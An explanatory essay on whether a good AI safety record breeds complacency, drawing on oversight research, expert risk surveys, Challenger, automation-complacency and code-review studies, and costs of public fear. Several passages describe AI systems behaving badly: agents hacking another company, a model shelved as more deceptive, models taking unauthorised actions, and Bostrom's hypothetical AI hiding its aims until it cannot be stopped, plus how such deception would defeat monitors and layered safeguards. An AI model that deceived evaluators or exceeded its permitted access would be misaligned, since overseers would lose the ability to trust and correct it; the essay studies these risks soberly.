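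The decision was also up to OpenAI. A company under more financial pressure, or with a different safety chief, might have decided otherwise. Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable, even if competitors carried on. The current version drops that commitment. Mowshowitz (2026) lists this among several criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may lead to wiser decisions, but it gives outsiders less reason to be confident about what the company will decide.

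An AI model is also easiest to stop before it is released. A company can delete a model that exists only on its own computers, but it can't get back copies that other people have downloaded.

### Does human oversight prevent errors?

In the nursing-care experiment, people trusted AI more when they learned that a human would take part in each decision. Many laws and company policies promise the same thing. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that this promise can reassure the public without making the decisions safer.

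Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of the algorithms that governments use, for example to help decide who gets benefits or who stays in jail before trial. The policies rely on a person to notice when the algorithm is wrong and overrule it. But research suggests that people often defer to an algorithm when it is mistaken, and that when they overrule it, they often replace a good recommendation with a worse one.

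The policies can then also cause harm. Because an official will have the final say, an agency may adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable. If the algorithm makes a mistake, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official, who may have had two minutes to review the case and no way to see how the algorithm reached its answer.

A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how human checks on software can fail. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software matched a blurry image from a shop's camera to his driving licence photo. The report on the match included a warning that the match was not grounds for an arrest. Several people handled the case after the match, and none of them stopped the mistake.

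Green still wants people involved in decisions. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that people can oversee it as the agency intends, instead of assuming they can. The public should be able to review that evidence before the agency goes ahead.

His evidence concerns fairly simple algorithms, and better training or more time might help some overseers. But overseeing AI more capable than people would be much harder. The essay *Returning to ARC* says that even researchers who are optimistic about monitoring usually expect it to break down eventually. Nobody knows when that will happen, but once it does, people who have to rely on advice from AI systems they don't trust could not recognise malicious behaviour even if someone pointed it out.

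### The case for optimism

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no leading AI company had published a policy that tied its safeguards to the dangerous abilities of its models. Companies had also rarely held back a model for safety reasons, though OpenAI delayed the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and the International AI Safety Report counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. By late 2026, researchers were testing which kinds of alignment training worked, companies had paused training and shelved a nearly finished model, and outsiders were publishing their disagreements with a company's own risk assessment.

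Some of these steps required sacrifices from Anthropic. Amodei's examples include strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to the company's Mythos model, and support for a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular in the industry. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of the company, accepts that these sacrifices were substantial.

Current models also behave fairly well most of the time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he doesn't think this solves the problem for more capable ones. Still, fairly well-behaved models give researchers time to learn and systems they can study.

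Optimists can add that no safeguard has to be perfect. The International AI Safety Report recommends several layers of protection, so that one catches what another misses. Suppose alignment training, monitoring and human review each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand.

This calculation is weak because it assumes that the layers fail independently. *Returning to ARC* argues that failures of different methods are probably highly correlated, because many of the methods depend on people recognising bad behaviour. If the same cunning behaviour goes unnoticed in training and fools both the monitor and the human reviewer, three layers offer little more protection than one. The layers probably help a lot with today's models, whose mistakes are often visible. How much they would help with AI more capable than people depends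 on whether researchers can find safeguards that fail for different reasons.

### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Experts disagree widely about the risk. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

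A 2022 forecasting tournament produced lower estimates. AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The two groups debated for months and barely changed each other's minds. Both underestimated AI progress: superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This doesn't prove their extinction estimates wrong, but it is a reason not to take much comfort from them.

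Some people close to the technology are far more worried. Hubinger's estimate is above 10% within a decade. Benton (2026) gives no number but warns that humanity may not survive. That statement, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, was one of several by departing researchers that September. AI safety researchers probably chose their field partly because they were worried, just as many people who build AI chose to because they expected good from it. Averaging the two groups' estimates would not remove either bias.

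The public seems more pessimistic than most experts, though pollsters seldom ask both groups the same question. In the poll of voters that Jain describes, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Most of the researchers Grace surveyed would disagree if "likely" means more than an even chance. In 2024, Pew did ask both groups about AI in daily life, and 51% of American adults but 15% of AI experts were more concerned than excited.

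The gap between public and expert estimates is smaller than it looks, because many people who tell a pollster that extinction is likely may only mean that it is a serious possibility. Even the experts' lower figures are not very reassuring. A 5% chance of extinction is about five times an American's lifetime chance of dying in a road crash, and it would apply to everyone at once. Someone who accepted the median researcher's estimate could reasonably be more afraid than many of the people counted as concerned in polls.

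## Can a good safety record make people careless?

Few people will read a company's risk report, so most will judge AI by what it has done so far. If several more years pass without a disaster, many will conclude that the danger was small. They may be right, and it makes sense to watch a machine less closely once it has proved reliable. Complacency means being less watchful than the actual risk requires, so a good record makes people complacent only if they relax more than it justifies.

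### Bostrom's scenario

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how a good safety record could lead people into a catastrophe. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints the passage, which goes roughly as follows.

1. AI takes over more cars, trains, robots and weapons. It mostly works well, with occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic.
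2. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement, so engineers make it smarter. Accidents become rarer, and people conclude from real data that smarter AI is safer AI.
3. People who predicted catastrophe keep turning out to be wrong, and they lose credibility.
4. Large industries, national security and many scientists' careers come to depend on AI.
5. Researchers test a far more general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment where it should be unable to do harm. Its behaviour improves as they make it smarter, so they let it out.
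6. Once the AI is strong enough, it stops cooperating and pursues aims its makers never intended.

More intelligence makes an AI safer up to a certain point and more dangerous after it, a change Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. People don't see that point coming because the AI's safety record until then is excellent.

The AI does not need to have planned this from the start. Suppose its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do so only by giving helpful answers and making money, and it gets better at both. Then it works out that it could please the sponsor more reliably by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brain, and it hides the idea until nobody can stop it. In a stranger variant, an AI that does not mind being shut down malfunctions in a way that misleads its engineers into thinking they have learned how to prevent such faults. They then put more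 trust in the next system, which has similar aims.

### How much of the scenario has come true?

Smarter AI models have been safer only in some respects. GPT-6 Astra follows safety restrictions more reliably than its predecessor, and later Claude models misbehave less in tests. But in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and OpenAI shelved a model that was reportedly more deceptive. The early accidents in Bostrom's story happen because the AI is not smart enough. OpenAI's agents could break into other computers only because they were so capable, so people have had a warning that Bostrom's characters never get.

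People who warn of catastrophe also still have an audience. Americans are about as worried as they were in 2023, and the resignations of September 2026 attracted wide attention. But the warnings may lose credibility over time. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within a decade also sees a 90% chance that the decade will pass safely. If it does, many people will remember the warning as a false alarm, even if 10% was a good estimate.

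Bostrom's account of money and careers best fits the present. AI companies need enormous investments, and Anthropic has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop even if its competitors don't. But OpenAI has paused training and given up a release, so Bostrom overstates his case when he calls the outcome "preordained" because people have invested too much to pull back.

The least certain premise is that a capable AI would behave well because good behaviour serves its aims. Such an AI would need to have aims that its developers did not intend, understand that people might correct or replace it if they found out, and hide those aims in every test. Bostrom's story shows how this could happen, but not how likely it is.

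An AI that behaved well only for its examiners should deceive less when it suspects a test. In *Trilemma* (2026), researchers had AI agents work for imaginary employees in situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing the job could conflict. In 90 of 350 cases (26%), the agent wrote something that treated the situation, the people or the data as invented. The researchers compared cases with and without this suspicion for two of the employees' agents, and found no difference in whether the agent deceived. This is mildly reassuring about the models in the experiment, but a more capable model might not write down its suspicions.

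### What do 1,000 clean trials prove?

Suppose an AI system has handled 1,000 loan applications without a serious error. That record limits how often it can plausibly make serious errors, but doesn't show that the system never makes them.

If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). When *n* is large, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, as long as they have treated more than 30 patients.

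| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, 1,000 trials would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A 0.3% failure rate might be acceptable in a system that recommends films, but a system that approves a million payments a day would fail 3,000 times a day.

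The bound is a pessimistic limit rather than a best guess. The true rate may be far lower, and people often have other reasons to think so, such as knowing how a machine works. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such knowledge in the estimate, and warns that a deliberately cautious figure can backfire when people use it in later decisions. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds. A regulator who relied on the combined figure might reject a safe system.

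A clean record is therefore real evidence, and people are right to be reassured by it when conditions stay the same. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of the rule lists two relevant conditions, that the trials are independent and that the probability of failure is constant, but AI can break both.

The system may change. If a company replaces the model behind its loan program, the 1,000 clean decisions came from the old model. They are still relevant if the new model is similar, but they don't justify using *n* = 1,000 in the formula for the new one. AI companies release new models every few months, often under the same name, so users may credit a new model with its predecessor's record.

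An AI may also be moved to a setting where its safety record is less informative. A chatbot's answers to a million questions about recipes are little evidence of how it would manage a power station. A million conversations may also amount to far fewer than a million independent trials, because they all involve copies of one model. Every copy may share a flaw that causes failure only in some unusual situation, and the record won't reveal it until that situation arises.

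The system's incentives may also change, as they do in Bostrom's scenario. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden aims, and that a model without them always passes its tests. If a model with hidden aims concealed them so poorly that it passed only 20% of the time, a pass would lower the chance of hidden aims from 10% to about 2%. But if it concealed them well enough to pass 95% of the time, a pass would lower the chance only to about 9.5%, and engineers would learn almost nothing from the same perfect score.

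### Driverless cars and rare catastrophes

People in San Francisco grew more favourable to driverless cars after living with them, and the cars have a safety record that outsiders can check. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many failure-free miles such cars would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. They would need 275 million miles without a death, because Americans suffer only about one road death per 100 million miles. They would need 3.9 million miles without an injury, which a large fleet can cover in days.

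Injuries and minor crashes are thus common enough for researchers to learn from them long before they have enough data on deaths. Police, insurers and passengers can all see a crash. The company can then change the software, and the next few million miles will help show whether the change worked. A crash also harms only a few people, so society can tolerate learning this way.

If an AI catastrophe could happen only once, people could not estimate its risk by counting past cases. Suppose a certain way of building AI had a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of ten years without one would be about 82%, compared with 100% if there were no risk. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore barely help people distinguish a safe technology from one that would probably cause a catastrophe within 35 years. To learn more, people would need to study smaller failures that share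 a cause with the large one, or understand the system well enough to predict its behaviour.

### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but didn't, at least partly by luck. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found that near misses can make people less careful, when they should make them more so.

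Researchers asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate an imaginary project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. So the NASA participants, like the students, judged the manager by the outcome and gave little weight to luck.

In further experiments, people who learned of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley found that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Someone can believe that a storm is as likely to destroy his house as before, yet fear it less because the last one missed. The riskier choice would be easier to defend if people had lowered their estimate, since surviving a danger may be evidence that the danger is small.

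Expertise does not reliably prevent carelessness. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a study in which both members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters chose less insurance after a near miss and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

Whether a near miss makes people careless depends on what they notice about it. PreventionWeb distinguishes between seeing it as a disaster that was avoided, which makes the system seem resilient, and seeing it as one that almost happened, which makes the system seem vulnerable. People who see the system as resilient become less likely to protect themselves, but paying attention to the harm the event could have caused can counteract this.

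When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people could have been reassured that the company noticed and the damage was limited. They could also have worried that the agents got in, and that agents that were more capable or wanted to cause harm might have done worse damage. OpenAI apparently took the event as a sign of weakness, since it paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic explained that its own model's hacking resulted from a misconfigured test. That explanation may be accurate and could encourage people to relax, but a test could be misconfigured again with a stronger model.

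### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape.

Before the Challenger accident, NASA knew that gas had damaged O-rings on earlier shuttle flights. It reassured itself by noting that the erosion on one flight had reached only a third of the ring's radius, while in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed and there is no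 safety factor. The O-rings were not meant to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

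The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the accident. By the exact version of the formula above, 24 clean flights give an upper bound of about 12% on the risk of a loss per flight, which is far too high to prove the managers right. The record could not have proved them wrong either, because if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was correct, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights. To establish a risk as low as 1 in 100,000 from success alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 clean flights, or more than 800 years of daily launches.

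The record of earlier rockets was better evidence than the run of successes. Louis Ullian, the safety officer for the launch range, had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, so the engineers had been roughly right.

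In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle's seals. She calls this the normalization of deviance, meaning that people gradually treat a departure from the expected standard as normal. After a flight with damaged seals, the next one often had less damage or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. When damage became frequent, they took that as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

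According to Vaughan, everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings, and people believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed the rules. Pressure to keep to the launch schedule encouraged them to carry on. Some engineers warned about the cold before the last flight, but Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that they lacked the data to persuade managers. NASA was in effect asking the engineers to prove that the shuttle was dangerous, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.

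NASA's standards also slipped. It originally certified engines for only half the time that two sample engines had run without failing. Feynman found that NASA eventually set the limit for one set of turbine blades at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which a crack had already appeared.

NASA lost another shuttle in 2003, when *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and a few days after the accident, the programme's manager discounted it as a cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it." NASA had made reforms after *Challenger*, but its safety offices still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Design World describes research by Peter Madsen, which found that NASA recorded near misses better when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of a project.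 Few people were reporting near misses when *Columbia* launched.

AI companies could slip in the same way if their models often broke small rules without serious harm. The unauthorised actions that testers recorded in 2026 are a reason for concern now, but if models keep taking such actions for five years and nothing terrible follows, engineers may begin to describe them as known behaviour. An independent evaluator could help by comparing each new incident with the standard the company set at the start, since people inside the company may compare it only with last year's incidents.

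### Watching a machine that rarely fails

NASA's engineers had noticed the damage and explained it away. People who supervise a reliable machine may not notice a failure at all.

In an experiment published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers had to step in whenever the system missed a fault. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability varied. When monitoring the engines was their only task, people caught nearly all of the faults.

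Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this kind of research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. Complacency therefore looks more like a reasonable way to divide attention than like laziness, though it goes wrong when the neglected machine fails.

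Better machines can make the problem worse. In a presentation for NASA, researchers argued that more automation helps more when it works but causes more trouble when it fails, because the person in charge has lost track of what is going on. They thought that making the machine's workings easier to see could help. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists handing control back to the person from time to time among the well-established ways to prevent complacency. Airports insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images so that screeners find something often enough to stay alert.

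### How closely do people check AI agents?

Programmers were among the first people to supervise AI agents every day, and researchers have measured how well they do it. An agent that writes code may ask for permission before it runs a command, or submit its finished work for a person to review.

The largest test of permission requests comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

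Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to make human review look bad. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. But the artificial environment cannot easily explain the drop during a session, because it was the same at the start.

Real users approve 97% of an agent's requests to run commands, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this alone does not show carelessness. When the agent presents a whole plan instead, users reject 39%, so they evidently pay attention when there is something worth judging. But a programmer approving a hundred obscure commands in an afternoon can hardly study each one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that users often escape this burden by approving everything in advance.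 In 80 of the 290 problem reports it examined, the user had turned on automatic approval.

Reviewers of finished code also seem to relax with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had written. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. A general lowering of standards can't explain the change, because approval of human programmers' code in the same projects fell over the same period, and the agents' submissions did not get smaller. But the study does not show how many of the approved changes contained errors, and some reviewers may have learned which agents deserved their trust.

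In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an agent's code, which let them count the errors. Thirty-six people each used the agent to complete six programming tasks. Some of the code was correct, some failed a visible check, and some passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

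Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single clean task came in between. This could mean that one success was enough to undo the effect of a warning, but the 11 tasks involved only six people, and hidden defects that came at any point after a visible failure were no easier to catch than those that came before one. The drop after a single clean task needs to be tested on more people.

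Participants caught 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the improvement also suggests that people check more carefully when they find out what they missed, and outside an experiment they often never find out.

There is also evidence that people keep checking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose with experience. People who stop approving every step may be watching the whole task and stepping in when something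 looks wrong. That can be better supervision, but only for mistakes they can see.

Teams can also become more careful. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' code that projects accepted without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human code. Experienced reviewers may still have looked less closely, as *Habituation at the Gate* suggests.

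Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who hand over their work to AI agents also gradually lose the skills they need to supervise it. A programmer who no longer writes code, for example, may find it hard to spot a subtle error in it. Mitchell and colleagues propose training, rotating supervisors and deliberate pauses that make people think. Theirs is a position paper, and the evidence that AI agents cause lasting loss of skill is still early.

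### Do people use up safety by taking more risks?

People may also respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, which researchers call risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had done this when the government required safer cars, and that their riskier driving had cancelled out the lives saved.

Later evidence is mixed. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, cars with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and their drivers took corners more sharply. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat belts saved lives in the United States without any clear sign that they made people drive more dangerously. In a 2019 review of 23 studies of bicycle helmets, 18 did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks. The difference may be because drivers can feel better brakes working and use them to go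 faster, whereas a seat belt does nothing until there is a crash.

On this evidence, it would be a mistake to oppose AI safeguards for fear that they might make people careless. But some safeguards, like better brakes, let a company or a user do more. If a program blocks an agent's most dangerous commands, people can leave the agent to work alone for hours. Green warned that a government agency may adopt a poor algorithm because an official will have the final say. In both cases people take a new risk because they trust the safeguard, so it has to be as good as they think.

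### Can gradual deployment catch faults while they are small?

AI companies often argue that releasing systems gradually is the safest way to learn about them, because users find faults that developers missed, and developers fix those faults before the systems become powerful enough to do great harm.

Feynman's report gives some support for this. Engineers usually test an engine's materials first, then its parts, then the whole, because a fault in one part is cheap to find and fix. NASA instead designed the shuttle's main engine all at once, which made faults expensive to trace. Even so, of about 16 serious problems in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 appeared in the first half and three in the second. Engineers found the faults by running the engine, and most did not recur.

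Modern AI is closer to the shuttle's engine than to one built from tested parts, since developers train a network as a whole and then look for faults. Gradual release should still reveal faults that appear in both small and large tasks, such as false statements or careless deletions. It may even reveal hidden aims, because if models improve gradually, one with bad aims will probably try to deceive people before it is good at it, and get caught. The misbehaviour seen in 2026 makes a treacherous turn without warning less plausible.

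How people respond to the warning matters just as much. If developers train away only the symptoms, as Anthropic largely did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety record will look as good as if they had removed the cause.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are optimistic for a broader reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread slowly through the economy because people and organisations take time to change, and that this will let society adapt. They also expect that an AI system will have to prove reliable on less important work before anyone gives it control of something important. They regard deceptive behaviour as an engineering problem that developers can work on during development and after release.

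The growth in reviews of agents' code fits their argument, as does The Decoder's report that agents were still rare outside software development in early 2026. But within software, people have been quick to give up control. Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. Slow adoption also helps most with faults that appear in minor work. It would not expose an AI that behaves well only until it is trusted with something important.

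## What do public fear and public calm change?

Fear can cause deaths when people or governments avoid one danger by accepting a larger one, as Americans did after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. It can also lead companies and governments to take precautions they would otherwise skip. So far, the US federal government has responded to fear of AI with more promises than laws, partly because few voters treat AI as a main concern.

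### Driving instead of flying

After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) estimated that about 1,595 people died over the next 12 months because travellers drove instead, six times the number of passengers who died on the four planes.

He first checked whether people had driven more. In the eight months before the attacks, Americans drove 0.9% more than a year earlier, which was normal growth. In the following 12 months they drove about 3% more, and then growth fell back to 0.5%. The rise was steepest on rural interstate highways, which people use for long trips.

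He then compared each month's fatal crashes with the average for the same month in the previous five years. The numbers had been very stable, and until August 2001 they were only about nine a month above that average. From October 2001 to September 2002 they were higher every month. After subtracting nine from each month's excess, Gigerenzer counted 1,505 extra fatal crashes, with an average of 1.06 deaths in each.

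One reply, which reuses the title of his earlier study, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, raises the question of whether he committed the ecological fallacy, drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals. Nobody knows whether any of the people who died had given up a flight. Some travellers may also have driven because new security checks made flying slower.

Gigerenzer's estimate of the deaths caused by avoiding planes is probably too high. Americans drove about 2.8 trillion miles a year at the time, with about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, driving 2% more than expected would add about 840 deaths, roughly half his estimate. Deaths per mile also rose in late 2001, perhaps because people under stress drove worse, but avoiding planes would not have caused that. Gigerenzer stressed that his number was an estimate, since he could not rule out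 every other explanation.

The fear was still a poor guide to the danger. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in 2003 that attacks on the scale of September 11 would have had to happen about once a month to make flying as dangerous as driving.

Fear did less harm in Spain. After bombs killed about 200 people on Madrid's commuter trains in March 2004, Spaniards avoided trains for about two months, but *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* found that highway traffic fell and road deaths did not increase. The harm a fear causes therefore depends on what people do to avoid the danger.

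### Burning coal instead of splitting atoms

Germany had planned since around 2000 to close its nuclear plants, and Angela Merkel's government had postponed the last closures into the 2030s. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, about 250,000 people protested, and the government returned to a deadline of 2022. It closed eight of the country's 17 reactors almost at once.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a machine learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, prices and power plants, and used it to predict how much each plant would have produced with and without the nuclear closures. They estimated that the closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year between 2011 and 2017. Hard coal replaced more than half of it, and imports and gas replaced most of the rest.

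The nuclear plant closures caused an estimated 1,100 more deaths a year through extra pollution. The estimated total cost was $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for the value of the lives lost. The expected savings from fewer accidents and less nuclear waste were about $0.2 billion a year, or $2 billion if the danger was ten times greater than usual estimates.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. When the economists used readings from air pollution monitors instead of the plants' reported emissions, their estimate of the value of the lives lost fell to $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. If the closures also led Germany to build more wind and solar power, the total cost would be about $10.4 billion. Jarvis and colleagues' later journal version put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, well below their first estimate.

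A very cautious government might still pay that much to avoid a disaster. Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely a disaster would have to be to justify the closures. Closing the reactors about a decade early would cost roughly $250 billion over 21 years, and an accident like Fukushima might cost $750 billion. The chance of such an accident in Germany during that time would therefore have to be about one in three. They cite an estimate that the world's reactors have a 50% chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of those reactors, so its chance over the 21 years would be about 1% or less, even if its reactors were no safer than average.

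In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported closing the country's nuclear plants. The public may have noticed the danger of nuclear power more than that of coal because people can link a nuclear accident to a particular reactor, while no doctor can link a patient's death to a particular coal plant.

### Could fear of AI be as costly?

Nobody has measured a similar death toll from fear of AI, but one could easily arise. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women led by Kristina Lång, breast cancer screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than ordinary screening. If a general fear of AI, which has little to do with reading X-rays, led patients or hospitals to refuse such a tool, some women would die as a result.

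Andreessen made a broader version of this argument in 2023, when he wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives". Suppose that advanced AI could eventually prevent one in ten of the roughly 60 million deaths worldwide each year. Delaying it by a year would then mean about six million more deaths, as well as the loss of any economic gains.

The usual reply is that too little fear could lead to a loss that can't be reversed. Americans went back to flying within about a year, and a government that has held back a useful technology can change its mind. That comes too late for the people who die during the delay, but humanity survives, whereas nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone.

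A loss of six million people is about 0.07% of the world's population, so a year's delay would save more of the people now alive, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. If the chance of extinction is 5%, the median AI researcher's estimate, that is about a seventieth of the risk. Someone who also counts future generations should accept a much longer delay.

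But the comparison assumes that the delay makes AI safer. It might if researchers used the time to learn how to control more capable systems. But if only the most careful companies stopped, others could catch up, and the world might lose the benefits without reducing the danger. President Trump has opposed slowing down on similar grounds, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

Jarvis and colleagues could show that fear had done harm because they had eight years of data on power plants and pollution. No similar data exist for AI more capable than people, so neither side can show that the other's fear is mistaken.

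### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Fear of extinction may also lead people to neglect the harm AI is doing now, such as spreading false information or treating job applicants unfairly. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this complaint. *Big bang, low bar* replied that, in risk management, a small chance of an enormous harm is enough to deserve attention.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

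Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not make people think AI was less capable of causing harm now, and in the first experiment they made people think it was more capable. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment.

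A person can apparently worry about both. But the participants only read a few headlines and answered questions, whereas a parliamentary committee or a charity has to divide a fixed amount of time or money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulators' attention. Some critics also think such talk attracts investment by making AI seem more powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm.

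### What do people want governments to do?

In a CBS News poll in September 2026, most Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly and under supervision, but they did not want it to stop, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in an AP-NORC poll later that month, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation.

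Other polls also find public support for supervising AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% of Americans want strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% want minimal regulation to promote innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a May poll in which 77% of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

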